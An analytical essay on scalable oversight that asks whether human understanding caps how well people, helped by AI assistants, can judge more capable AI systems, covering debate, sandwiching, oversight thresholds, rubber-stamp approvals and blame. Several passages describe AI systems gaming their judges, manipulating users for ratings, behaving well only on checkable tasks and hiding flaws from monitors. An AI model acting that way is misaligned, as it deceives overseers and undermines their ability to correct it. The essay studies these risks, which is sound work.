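# Human Understanding as the Limit on AI-Assisted Oversight

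## Overseeing a system that knows more than its overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge what an AI system produces or does, and can approve, correct or reject it. This is manageable while the people know the work at least as well as the system does. Once the system knows more, they have to judge work that they could not have done and may be unable to check. AI safety researchers call the search for ways to do this *scalable oversight*. Most of their proposals use other AI systems to help people judge, but they disagree about how far that help can go.

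Suppose a manager at an online shop, who cannot program, has to decide whether to approve a change to the code that handles refunds. One AI system wrote the change, which is about six thousand lines long. Another AI system reviewed it and sent her a single page recommending approval. The page describes the new code in plain English and lists two faults, which the coding system has since repaired. She can read the page, try out a refund on a test copy of the shop, and question the reviewing system. She cannot read the code, so she cannot see for herself whether it writes customers' card numbers to a file that anyone in the company can open.

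The manager is the *overseer*, the person or group whose approval or rejection decides whether an AI system's output goes into use. The system that wrote the refund code is the *overseen system*. The reviewing system is an *assistant*, an AI system that helps the overseer judge by criticising, explaining, summarising or arguing. The *capability gap* is how far the overseen system exceeds the overseer at the task she is judging.

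A capability gap between an AI system and its overseer is always specific to a task. Suppose a shop manager oversees a coding system that is changing how the shop handles refunds. She is a better judge than the system of whether to refund a customer who has lost the receipt, but she knows nothing about whether two refund requests that arrive at the same instant could both pay out. Because the same code change raises both questions, she can be competent to oversee part of it and unable to oversee the rest.

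### Training signal and gate

Her approval comes late in the process. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) points out that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training, which is meant to make AI systems behave as people want. People choose the data, supply the preferences from which the systems learn, audit the results and monitor the systems in use. In oversight, their judgement can serve as a training signal, which shapes what a system becomes, or as a gate, which determines what a system may do.

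The basic recipe for the training signal comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and normally the environment supplies the reward, as a video game supplies a score. In this method a human overseer takes over that job. She sees two short stretches of behaviour, σ¹ and σ², each a sequence of observations o and actions a, and picks the one she prefers. The method assumes that her choices follow some reward function r, so that she prefers σ¹ to σ² whenever

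r(o¹₀, a¹₀) + … + r(o¹ₖ₋₁, a¹ₖ₋₁) > r(o²₀, a²₀) + … + r(o²ₖ₋₁, a²ₖ₋₁).

She prefers the stretch whose steps add up to more reward. The system then learns to behave in ways she prefers while asking her as few questions as possible.

The inequality refers to what the overseer preferred, not to whether the behaviour was good, and the two can differ wherever she cannot tell good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of a system that learns from users' reported satisfaction. Satisfaction is easy to measure and usually goes along with real benefit, but a system that pursues it hard enough may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into high ratings. Recent papers call this *judge hacking*, which means learning to produce outputs that win the judge's approval without being correct. Carro,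 Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, trace the problem to people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, which an advanced system may learn to exploit.

At a gate, a person approves or rejects one particular action or release. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers this arrangement for systems that learn by trial and error, in which the system checks with a human before taking a potentially unsafe action. The paper notes that the system may need to take too many such actions for anyone to check, or take them too fast for anyone to judge. The system therefore has to be good at judging which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

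Releasing a whole system is also a gate, where people review a body of safety evidence instead of a code change. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems will produce much of that evidence. If the resulting assessment is too optimistic, people could deploy a misaligned system, one that does not pursue what they intended, before anyone catches the error.

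Mistakes do different damage in the two roles. A training signal consists of so many judgements that random errors may matter little, but errors in a consistent direction matter a great deal because the system learns to exploit them. At a gate, a single wrong approval can do serious damage if what it lets through cannot be undone. The roles can also overlap. If the company that makes the coding system trains it on which changes customers accept, the manager's approval is also a training signal, and later versions will learn from her failure to notice the card numbers.

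### Scalable oversight from 2016 to 2022

Amodei and colleagues introduced scalable oversight in 2016 as a problem of limited time. Their example was a robot that cleans an office. Its user wants a result that would please her if she spent a few hours examining it, but she can't do that for every training example. Training therefore has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether she seems happy when she sees the office or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns only from those signs has an incentive to hide the mess under the rug.

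For this problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly suggested a form of training in which the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions but is judged on its performance across all of them. The system then has to learn which easily checked signs predict the user's careful verdict, and under what conditions. A cleaning robot trained this way would gain nothing by hiding mess, because the absence of visible mess would then no longer predict the verdict. The user in this example is able to judge whether an office is clean but has little time to do it, and the research problem is how to use that time.

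By 2018 the problem included the overseer's limited ability as well as limited time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei sorted tasks by how performance on them can be evaluated. For some tasks a program can do this, as when it determines who won a game of Go. For others a person can demonstrate the task or judge the result. They called the remaining tasks "beyond human scale" and included economic policy and the security of a large computer network among the examples. A single person can neither perform such a task nor understand the material well enough to judge a system that does. She might eventually judge economic policy by watching growth for several years, but a system that had to wait for such judgments would learn very slowly. Giving the overseer more time with the material would have solved the cleaning robot's problem, but it does not solve this one.

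*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) redefined scalable oversight in terms of ability, as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervision had to stay reliable after systems reach broadly human-level performance, even when a system tries to mislead.

That definition made the problem hard to study because the systems it described did not yet exist. These researchers adopted *sandwiching*, a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenters pick a task at which the AI system is more capable than non-experts, who can neither do the task reliably nor judge how well the system does it, but less capable than experts, who can do both. The non-experts work with the system, using the oversight technique under test and no help from the experts, until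 they are convinced that it performs the task well. The experts then grade the result. Repeating the cycle shows how often the technique fails and how badly. In a sandwiching version of the refund case, the manager would work with both AI systems until she was satisfied, and a senior engineer would then read the code and tell her whether she was right to be satisfied.

Researchers hope that some technique will eventually succeed on the first attempt so consistently that the experts become unnecessary and people can use it on tasks where no experts exist. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike says he thinks sandwiching is a good way to measure progress but notes that it only works on tasks for which there are human experts one can trust. Success on those tasks is evidence about what would happen above the experts' level only by extrapolation.

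Definitions have continued to change since then. Carro and colleagues define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems "more intelligent than humans", a much stronger condition than a user having too little time to inspect her office. To cover the whole range, scalable oversight can be defined as methods meant to let people supervise AI systems accurately on tasks those people cannot do or check unaided.

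### What assistants can do, and the question they raise

In critique, an assistant points out faults in the output and the overseer checks whether each is real. In decomposition, someone splits a hard question into smaller ones, AI systems answer those, and the overseer combines the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A summary with citations shortens a long output and links each claim to the passage it is based on, so the overseer can look it up.

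Each of these replaces a judgement the overseer cannot make with one she can. The manager could never search six thousand lines for a leak. But if the assistant names a line, says it copies card numbers into a particular file and shows her where that file is, she can run a test refund and open the file. This works less well when the assistant reports nothing, because she cannot tell whether the code is sound or the assistant missed a fault.

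Leike plots task difficulty against AI progress. As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks it can tackle rises, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. He expects training on human ratings to start failing roughly where the two lines cross. AI assistance is meant to raise the human line, and he sketches a way to do this repeatedly. People can evaluate level-one tasks alone. An assistant trained only on those tasks helps them evaluate level-two tasks, in his example by finding bugs in a large body of code. An assistant trained on level-two tasks then helps with level three, and so on.

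He admits that people need some way of knowing when to trust the higher assistants, whose work people cannot evaluate directly. The system may also be better than its trainers at telling which level a task belongs to, and so may learn to behave well only on the tasks its trainers can check.

The question is whether assistance keeps raising the level of capability that people can oversee, or whether the person who makes the final decision sets a limit that no assistant can raise. Ordinary life offers some encouragement. Leike observes that people evaluate experts all the time on subjects they don't know, and that anyone who runs a company has to. Before AI systems could write refund code, the manager presumably approved code that one programmer had written and another had reviewed, and she understood it no better then.

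The programmers, however, had jobs and reputations to lose. Voudouris and colleagues argue that social norms and institutions make it reasonably safe to delegate work to people, but that AI systems remain unconstrained by them. These systems can also solve expert-level problems and still fail in ways nobody would expect, they add. If that is right, the manager's earlier confidence depended largely on conditions that no longer hold, and she now has to rely more on her own understanding of what she approves.

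### Why an overseer may fail to judge

An overseer can fail because the matter is too hard for her, because there is too much of it, or because she defers to the machine. Discussions of oversight often don't distinguish these causes. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, separates difficulty from volume, listing the cost of frequent human evaluation apart from the inherent complexity of what the systems do. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) find both problems in a case close to the manager's, in which people without programming skills describe the software they want and an AI system builds it. These users lack the expertise, time and attention to check the software, and often they never specified what they wanted in enough detail to check it against.

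One way to tell the three failures apart is by what would fix them. If the manager could read code but had forty such changes to approve in one morning, more time would help. If she had a free week but could not read code, she would need expertise, or an assistant that could make up for her lack of it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls certain research tasks "fuzzy", meaning that they have no clear evaluation criteria and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. On such tasks, a second or third expert may well make the same mistake as the first, so agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are right.

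Overseers with the time and skill to check a system's work may still defer to it. An engineer with a free afternoon may approve the refund code unread because the assistant recommended it and has been right on the last fifty changes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, on oversight under the European Union's AI Act, discusses both this bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human's prediction even when the machine's is more accurate. An overseer with that aversion would send sound code back. If overseers fail systematically in either direction, having a human in place gives a false sense of security.

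Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. A one-page summary saves the manager from reading six thousand lines, but she then has nothing to check it against, which makes it easier to defer. Hiring a senior engineer to read every change would deal with the difficulty, but only until the coding system produced changes faster than the engineer could read them.

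## The argument that human understanding sets the limit

To claim that the overseer sets a limit, one has to say what the limit applies to. Let c stand for the capability of the overseen system at some task, and a for the assistance that the overseer has. Let d(c, a) be the chance that she catches a bad output from a system of that capability with that assistance, and let d* be the chance that the situation requires. The *oversight threshold* is then

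T(a) = the largest c for which d(c, a) ≥ d*.

Suppose the online shop wants its manager to catch nineteen out of twenty bad code changes, so that d* = 0.95. On her own, she may reach that rate only when overseeing a system that rewords the refund page, which she can read. With a reviewing system that names faults and shows her where to look, she may also reach it when overseeing a more capable system that rewrites the payment code. The reviewing system has then raised T by the difference in capability between the systems she can oversee with and without its help.

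The definition assumes that bad outputs get harder to catch as the system gets more capable. It also has to hold false alarms fixed, because a manager who rejected every change would catch every bad one and would have no limit. The value of d* also depends on how much work there is to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes a hypothetical case in which AI-assisted development triples the number of applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. The agency would need a higher d* to keep harmful approvals at their earlier number.

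There is *no ceiling* if T grows without bound as a improves. There is a *soft ceiling* if T keeps growing but each gain takes more assistance than the last. If each step took ten times as much assistance as the one before, overseers could in principle reach any level but in practice would soon stop. There is a *hard ceiling* if T never passes some level H, however good the assistance, because H depends on the overseers, not the assistance.

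Even without a ceiling, oversight fails if the overseen systems' capability grows faster than T. A hard ceiling does no harm if nobody builds a system above H.

### Five premises

The argument that human understanding sets the limit runs as follows.

1. A person makes the final decision on whether to use an AI system's output.
2. That decision protects anyone only if it separates good outputs from bad ones.
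3. To separate them, the person has to comprehend something about the case.
4. Assistance extends her comprehension only so far.
5. The capability of AI systems keeps growing.

Therefore T never passes some H, and sooner or later people will be approving the work of systems beyond it.

The limit follows from premises 2 to 4, and premise 5 explains why people will reach it. "Only so far" could mean that assistance stops helping or that it helps less and less. The conclusion requires that it stop helping. If it helps less and less, the argument shows only that further improvements in oversight take more and more resources.

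*Flow-by-Flow* accepts premise 1 on grounds of accountability. Somebody has to answer for the result, so if a reviewer delegates her checking to an AI system, somebody has to verify what the system did, and that chain ends with a human reviewer whose capacity is limited. In a 2025 essay on using AI systems to do alignment research, Joe Carlsmith describes the alternative, "hand-off", in which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. He also describes a halfway arrangement, in which people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. Work then no longer has to wait for approval, but finding the problem still takes an overseer with a high enough d. The decision to hand off is also a human approval, and it has greater consequences than approving any single output.

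Premise 2 is the least disputed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, treats human oversight as another stage of verification whose reliability has to be established. It criticizes developers for often citing a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person verifies or how their accuracy is tracked. Approval can also settle who is to blame for a harm such as leaked card numbers, but only after the harm has happened.

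The disagreement over premise 3 is about how much the person must understand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if she can see into it independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* agrees that she needs context but denies that she needs to understand every internal computation, since limited permissions and automated checks can keep a system's actions within bounds that people can assess. The best reason to think that very little understanding might be enough comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) recounts, the original work on debate showed how, with the right protocol, a weak verifier can judge claims about computations it could not carry out itself. The same paper warns that human verifiers have weaknesses that this mathematics leaves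 out. The framing of truthful evidence affects how people interpret it, so an overseer could reach the correct verdict and still be left with an interpretation that the AI system chose for her. Premise 3 requires only that she understand something, and what that must be is a separate question.

### Yudkowsky's claim and the optimists' reply

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, defended a strong version of it in 2022. He claimed that people cannot check any AI output powerful enough to let them prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He reasons that people cannot do this now, so a system that found a way would have worked out things about the world that they do not know. Without that knowledge, they could not trace all the consequences of its plan. If they could, he thinks, the system would be weaker than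 they are in that domain, and so too weak to help. He compares this to giving someone in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. That person still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws he has never heard of.

The step from "people could not have found the plan" to "people cannot check the plan" is doubtful, because people have long disputed whether checking is easier than doing. The argument also does not establish a hard ceiling, because catching bad plans with probability d* requires much less than tracing *all* of their consequences. For example, the man with the air conditioner could test it by building it, switching it on and holding his hand in front of it.

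Yudkowsky replies that people cannot test a dangerous enough system by building it, because they do not get a second try. His claim is therefore strongest for plans whose failure nobody can undo, and much weaker for refund code, which the manager can run on a test copy of the shop.

Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in research and development, verifying is much easier than generating in virtually every domain. He gives no evidence beyond that general experience and labels his list of disagreements "mostly stated without argument", but he does describe a mechanism. Developers can use training to search for an AI system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, without assuming that it wants to help them.

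The optimists' main reply is that a system's danger should be measured against overseers who have AI assistants, whereas Yudkowsky pictures a powerful system facing people who have only their own knowledge. The assistants come from the same technology as the system and improve along with it. If some kind of training teaches a system to plan a year ahead, similar training may teach an assistant to find flaws in a year-long plan. The gap between the system and an unaided person could then grow forever while the gap between the system and an assisted person stayed small. Christiano applies the same idea to training when he says he is most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the system they train.

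The reply works only if the overseer can use what the assistants find. Suppose the reviewing system correctly reports that two refund requests arriving together will both pay out, and the coding system replies that they won't. If the manager cannot tell which is right, a better reviewer has not raised T. Christiano concedes part of this in a footnote, where he writes that most known training approaches "consistently top out" at questions that humans could answer with a lot more computing power, which does not always seem good enough. This amounts to a hard limit for those approaches, with H well above what any unaided person could do. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he left open whether every method has such a limit. He asked whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is of a kind that humans "fundamentally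 can't understand".

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims to prove a hard limit on scalable oversight. It starts from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The paper extends this result to systems that modify themselves, and argues that scalable oversight must fail in one of two ways. An overseer weaker than the system has a blind spot, and some self-modification will fall inside it. An overseer strong enough to have no such blind spot is itself a self-modifying AI that nobody can verify, and adding more overseers only passes the problem to the next one.

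Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only certainty about every possible system. The threshold requires only a probability d* on the outputs that overseers receive. Most programs people write are very unlike the cases that make Rice's theorem true. The result would matter more if a misaligned system were deliberately searching for the blind spot, because the worst case would then no longer be rare.

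### Crowd workers and string theory

Carlsmith gives the most persuasive example for premise 4. In it, a giant team of crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online and have no special training, has to evaluate a new piece of research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of theoretical physics. Carlsmith thinks they would be badly placed to judge it, even if they could break the job into many smaller tasks and listen to AI systems debate the relevant points. He suggests that human string theorists might be in a similar position if AI systems produced superhuman string theory.

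Nobody has run this thought experiment, and it supports premise 4 for only one kind of overseer. If the crowd workers fail however good the debate is, they have a hard ceiling, and their H is lower than that of a physicist who would follow the same debate easily. The example suggests only by analogy that the physicists have an H too. The crowd workers lack concepts that other people already have and could teach them, whereas the physicists would lack concepts that perhaps no human has and that AI systems might or might not be able to teach.

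*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives a reason to expect the crowd workers to fail. Some work has a bounded check, a limited procedure that settles whether it is right. The paper argues that research-level argument has none, so verifying it takes the same competence as producing it. A student who can state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it may also struggle to validate an AI-generated argument that uses it. The paper adds that people are poor judges of their own comprehension. According to the studies it cites, students who feel sure that they have grasped a technical text are only slightly more likely to have grasped it. So the crowd workers may judge badly while feeling that the debate made everything clear.

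If the AI systems spent six years teaching the crowd workers physics, some of the workers would become string theorists and could judge the paper. Human understanding would then be a soft limit, set by the time teaching takes. The workers would also not have to follow the proof if the paper's main result were a theorem that a computer program could verify line by line. They would still have to know whether the theorem meant what the paper claimed, and Carlsmith points out that formal methods cannot settle whether a formalisation captures the idea behind it. An experimental test would help even more, but he notes that debates in theoretical physics are harder to resolve when the theories make no testable predictions.

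In a footnote to his remark about string theorists, Carlsmith says he thinks it would help a lot if they could get AI systems to imitate their judgement well enough. The imitation would help with speed and numbers in any case. To raise H, though, it would have to stay sound on papers that the string theorists themselves could not judge, and nobody could establish that from the output alone. The evidence would have to come from how the imitators were trained and how they behave elsewhere, an approach Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation.

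The example also concerns strongly superhuman research. Carlsmith's practical goal is only for people to evaluate alignment research at the level of the best human experts, which he considers substantially easier. A hard ceiling would be tolerable for that goal if H were a little above that level.

### Whether capability keeps growing

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on premise 5. Christiano expects AI systems to end up "wildly superhuman" and sees no strong technological hurdle around the human level. But Carlsmith argues that people who cannot tell good work from bad have trouble training a system to do good work, so difficulty with evaluation slows down capability as well as oversight. AI systems already cheat on the coding tasks that matter for building better AI systems. If difficulty with evaluation slowed capability everywhere, c would tend to stall not far above T, because both would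 depend on the same human ability to judge.

It does not hold everywhere. Developers can train a system to predict internet text by reducing a single measure of error, without anyone having to understand the predictions. Skill gained this way may carry over to work that nobody can score. So premise 5 is safest for abilities that can be scored automatically, and most doubtful for fields such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where Carlsmith says the main tool of evaluation is thinking and arguing.

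Premise 5 is also a prediction about what people will choose to build, and they could choose to stop at H. Christiano considers stopping there a difficult policy problem, since it needs a kind of coordination between countries that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer.

### Evidence that would tell the ceilings apart

A hard ceiling depends on the overseers, so an experiment could look for one by varying the overseers and the assistants separately. Experimenters would choose a task whose answers they know, recruit several groups of overseers with different backgrounds, and estimate T for each group paired with each of several assistants of increasing strength. If the ceiling is hard, each group's threshold will level off at its own height and stay there even with a stronger assistant. If a stronger assistant raises the threshold, the weaker assistant was the limit. If thresholds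 keep rising but each rise takes a larger improvement in the assistant, the ceiling is soft over the range tested.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, have a mathematical model in which one can see how such results would arise. A monitor plays against a usually stronger AI system that is trying to get past it. Each has a rating on the Elo scale from chess, and the monitor wins with probability

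p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the monitor's rating at the game and E_H its opponent's. If we require p ≥ 0.95, the monitor needs a rating about 510 points above its opponent's. The model assumes that a player's rating at a game is flat until it has enough general capability to play, then rises in a straight line, then goes flat again once it has mastered the game. If the monitor reaches its upper plateau while its opponent can still improve, T has a hard ceiling. If the opponent reaches its plateau and the monitor climbs 510 points above it, the monitor can hold off an opponent of any capability. Because the rise is a straight line, the model cannot produce a soft ceiling.

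Results differed across the games that Engels and colleagues tested. In debates over a set of questions about common misconceptions, the debaters' ratings stayed level as the models got more capable and the judges' ratings rose, which favours the overseer. When one model hid a flaw in a program and another inspected it, the hiding model's rating rose steeply and the inspector's hardly rose. The more capable models were better at producing a hidden flaw that worked but no better at getting a working one past the inspector, so this result is less bad for oversight than it looks. Every player in these games was an AI system, so the plateaus are in models' ratings and do not measure H.

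Data from practice cannot fill the gap yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

Experiments of this kind are also limited in what they can establish, because over a short range a curve that rises ever more slowly looks like one that approaches a fixed H. People who believe in a hard ceiling rarely give a value for H, so if the threshold rises past one level, they can place H higher. People who deny the ceiling can always blame a flat curve on the assistant. Believers would have to name in advance a level that no assisted group of a given background will pass, and deniers would have to name an assistant good enough that its failure would count as evidence of a ceiling.

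Sandwiching no longer works above the level of human experts. Experimenters can instead plant errors in correct work and count how many the overseers find, but this tests only for errors that people were able to think of. They can also wait to see how the work turns out, but this can take years, as with economic policy, and the result comes too late if a plan fails in a way nobody can undo.

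## What an approval is worth and when it is a rubber stamp

The oversight threshold depends on the overseer's *catch rate* d, the chance that she rejects a bad output. How far to trust her approvals depends on d and also on her *false alarm rate* f, the chance that she rejects a good output, and the *base rate* b, the share of outputs that are bad before review.

She approves a share 1 − d of the bad outputs and a share 1 − f of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of approved outputs that are bad is

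b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

A *rubber stamp* is an approval that is as likely when the output is bad as when it is good. In that case d = f and the formula reduces to b, so anyone who learns of the approval knows no more about the output than before. An approval can be a rubber stamp even if the reviewer is sincere and works hard. If the shop manager spends a week on refund code she cannot read, and would have approved it with or without the leak of card numbers, her approval is a rubber stamp.

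A rubber-stamp approval can still have a large effect if an action cannot go ahead without it. But Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, do not count someone who clicks "approve" without genuine judgement as an overseer.

The same rule is simpler in odds. The odds that an approved output is bad are the odds before review multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − f). This ratio is 1 for a rubber stamp and gets closer to 0 the more an approval is worth.

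Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones approves 2 bad outputs and about 940 good ones, so 0.21% of what she approves is bad. If she instead rejected 5% of the outputs at random, she would remove good and bad ones in the same proportion, on average, and 1% of what she approved would be bad, the same as with no review.

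| Review of 1,000 outputs, 10 of them bad | Rejected | Approved | Bad but approved | Bad share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Rejects 5% at random | 50 | 950 | 9.5 | 1% |
| Catches 80%, false alarms 5% | 57.5 | 942.5 | 2 | 0.21% |
| Catches 20%, false alarms 5% | 51.5 | 948.5 | 8 | 0.84% |

An auditor who saw only the rejection rates, 5% and 5.75%, could hardly tell the random reviewer from the good one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why, and how long they take. But it warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and it also asks for qualitative reviews of individual cases.

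The last row of the table shows what can happen when the overseen system shifts towards outputs that reviewers tend to pass. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of the faults that show up in a test run and 5% of those that don't. When five in six faults are visible, she catches 80% overall. If training rewards the system for approval, it pushes the system to avoid visible faults more than hidden ones. Once only one in six faults is visible, she catches 20%. She works as hard as before and rejects nearly as many outputs, but the share of bad outputs among those she approves is four times as high.

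According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts of the code. This shortcut catches only faults that make a test fail.

### When nearly everything passes

A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is a rubber stamp, since a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything was good. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 search warrant applications in the US state of Utah. Judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. Those rates could come from judges who sign anything, or from careful judges if the police have learned not to send them weak applications.

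The time judges spent on each warrant is better evidence. The median review lasted three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds of opening it. After accounting for length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges probably did not read many warrants carefully or in full. They also read a random sample of the warrants and found some where review had clearly failed. Members of the Utah judiciary dispute the conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026). Clear failures show that d is below 1, but not that it is as low as f. To find out how low d is, someone would have to identify a set of applications without legal grounds and count how many the judges approved.

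Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct measurement for AI systems. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user's permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, but Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex. To test this, it had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

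Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers. If it matched the 3% of requests that ordinary users reject, the ratio (1 − d)/(1 − f) was 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89, so an approval lowered the odds of danger by about 11%. After fifty requests the ratio was about 0.98, making an approval almost a rubber stamp. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the post explains why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

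### Deference, negligence and blame

Suppose the manager approves every change by one programmer without reading it, because an outside firm audited his last five hundred changes and found them sound. Each approval is a rubber stamp, because she would approve a bad change as readily as a good one. But she has good reason to expect each change to be sound, because the audit showed that he rarely makes bad ones. This is *justified deference*, in which the approver has good independent grounds to trust the source.

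In such a case, the audits provide the protection. Her approval adds something only if she would stop approving his work after a bad audit, or if she refuses to approve changes from unaudited programmers without reading them. Her catch rate d equals her false alarm rate f on this programmer's changes, but d may be well above f across all programmers. Both rates are therefore meaningful only for a stated set of outputs.

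If a manager approves code exactly when an AI reviewer recommends approval, her catch rate and false alarm rate are the same as the AI's. Her approval is then informative to someone who knows nothing else about the code, but it adds no information for someone who has already read the AI's recommendation.

Her grounds for trust also have to be independent of the system she is judging. The coding system's own reports would not count, and neither would those of a reviewing system with the same blind spots. Baum and Laux add that an overseer can lose her independence gradually. In their example, a clinician works with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that she comes to recognise danger in the system's terms, even when she overrules it.

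Reviewers can also defer to cope with overload. *Flow-by-Flow* describes overworked reviewers who judge applications by the applicant's affiliation or reputation. From outside, the institution appears to function as before. Relying on reputation or affiliation is justified only if somebody has checked that reputation correlates with quality in the work under review. Otherwise it harms applicants who have no reputation to rely on, as well as people affected by the errors reviewers miss.

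Negligence is about whether the approver took reasonable care. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, analyses it with the Learned Hand formula from American law, under which a person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm times its size L:

B < P × L.

If one change in a hundred leaks card numbers and a leak costs the shop $50,000, the expected loss is $500 per change. If an engineer would find any leak for $200, a manager who approves a change without hiring one is negligent, because the check costs less than the expected loss. Htin contrasts this with a hospital tool that detects tumours from patterns no human eye can see. If the hospital asks a doctor to verify the tool's findings, her burden is practically infinite, so comparing it with the expected loss either gives no usable answer or implies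 that she was not negligent. Her approval could be careful and blameless but still a rubber stamp, because she cannot see the patterns she is asked to verify.

An organisation may also keep an approval because it settles who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for people who are held responsible when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. They protect the technology by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Newspapers blamed human error when a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down in 1979, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

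Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. Its operators could learn of a malfunction only from patients who reported pain, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had also already found the cause by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. The shop manager with her one-page summary is more like the operators at Three Mile Island. She had some information and formal authority, so it would be easy to say afterwards that she should have known.

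In such cases the driver may deserve some of the blame, but not most of it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misclassified her. Uber had also disabled the car's own automatic braking. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver had been streaming a television show, but Htin regards that as the predictable result of asking someone to passively monitor a system that nearly always works.

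### A treaty, an operation and a perfect record

A minister signing a treaty that allocates radio frequencies cannot tell whether its tables are right. Among drafts that her officials have cleared, she would sign a faulty table as readily as a correct one. She would not sign a draft that they opposed, so her signature reflects their judgement. She can also tell whether the treaty commits the government to something it does not want. Her signature is therefore a rubber stamp for technical faults but may be a real check for political ones, so anyone estimating d must first say what counts as bad.

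A patient who consents to surgery usually cannot judge the surgeon's technique, but she can judge better than others whether a better chance of survival is worth a risk to her voice. Her consent is therefore evidence about whether the operation suits her. It also matters in a way that no catch rate measures, because the surgeon needs her permission to operate on her body, and operating without it would wrong her even if she benefited.

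A reviewer who has approved everything because everything was good has the same record as a reviewer who never looks, and that record contains no bad outputs from which to calculate d. The definition therefore has to refer to what a reviewer would have done with a bad output. Baum and Laux draw the same distinction for a person who monitors a system and deliberately does not intervene. By staying vigilant, she still certifies the output, because she would have stopped a defective one.

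### Planted errors

Finding out what a reviewer would do with a bad output requires giving her one. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI tool for finding mistakes in published AI papers, shows why ordinary records are not enough. The researchers could measure how many of the tool's warnings were right by checking the 316 potential mistakes it flagged in 60 papers. But to measure how many mistakes it missed, they needed papers whose mistakes they already knew, so they inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers.

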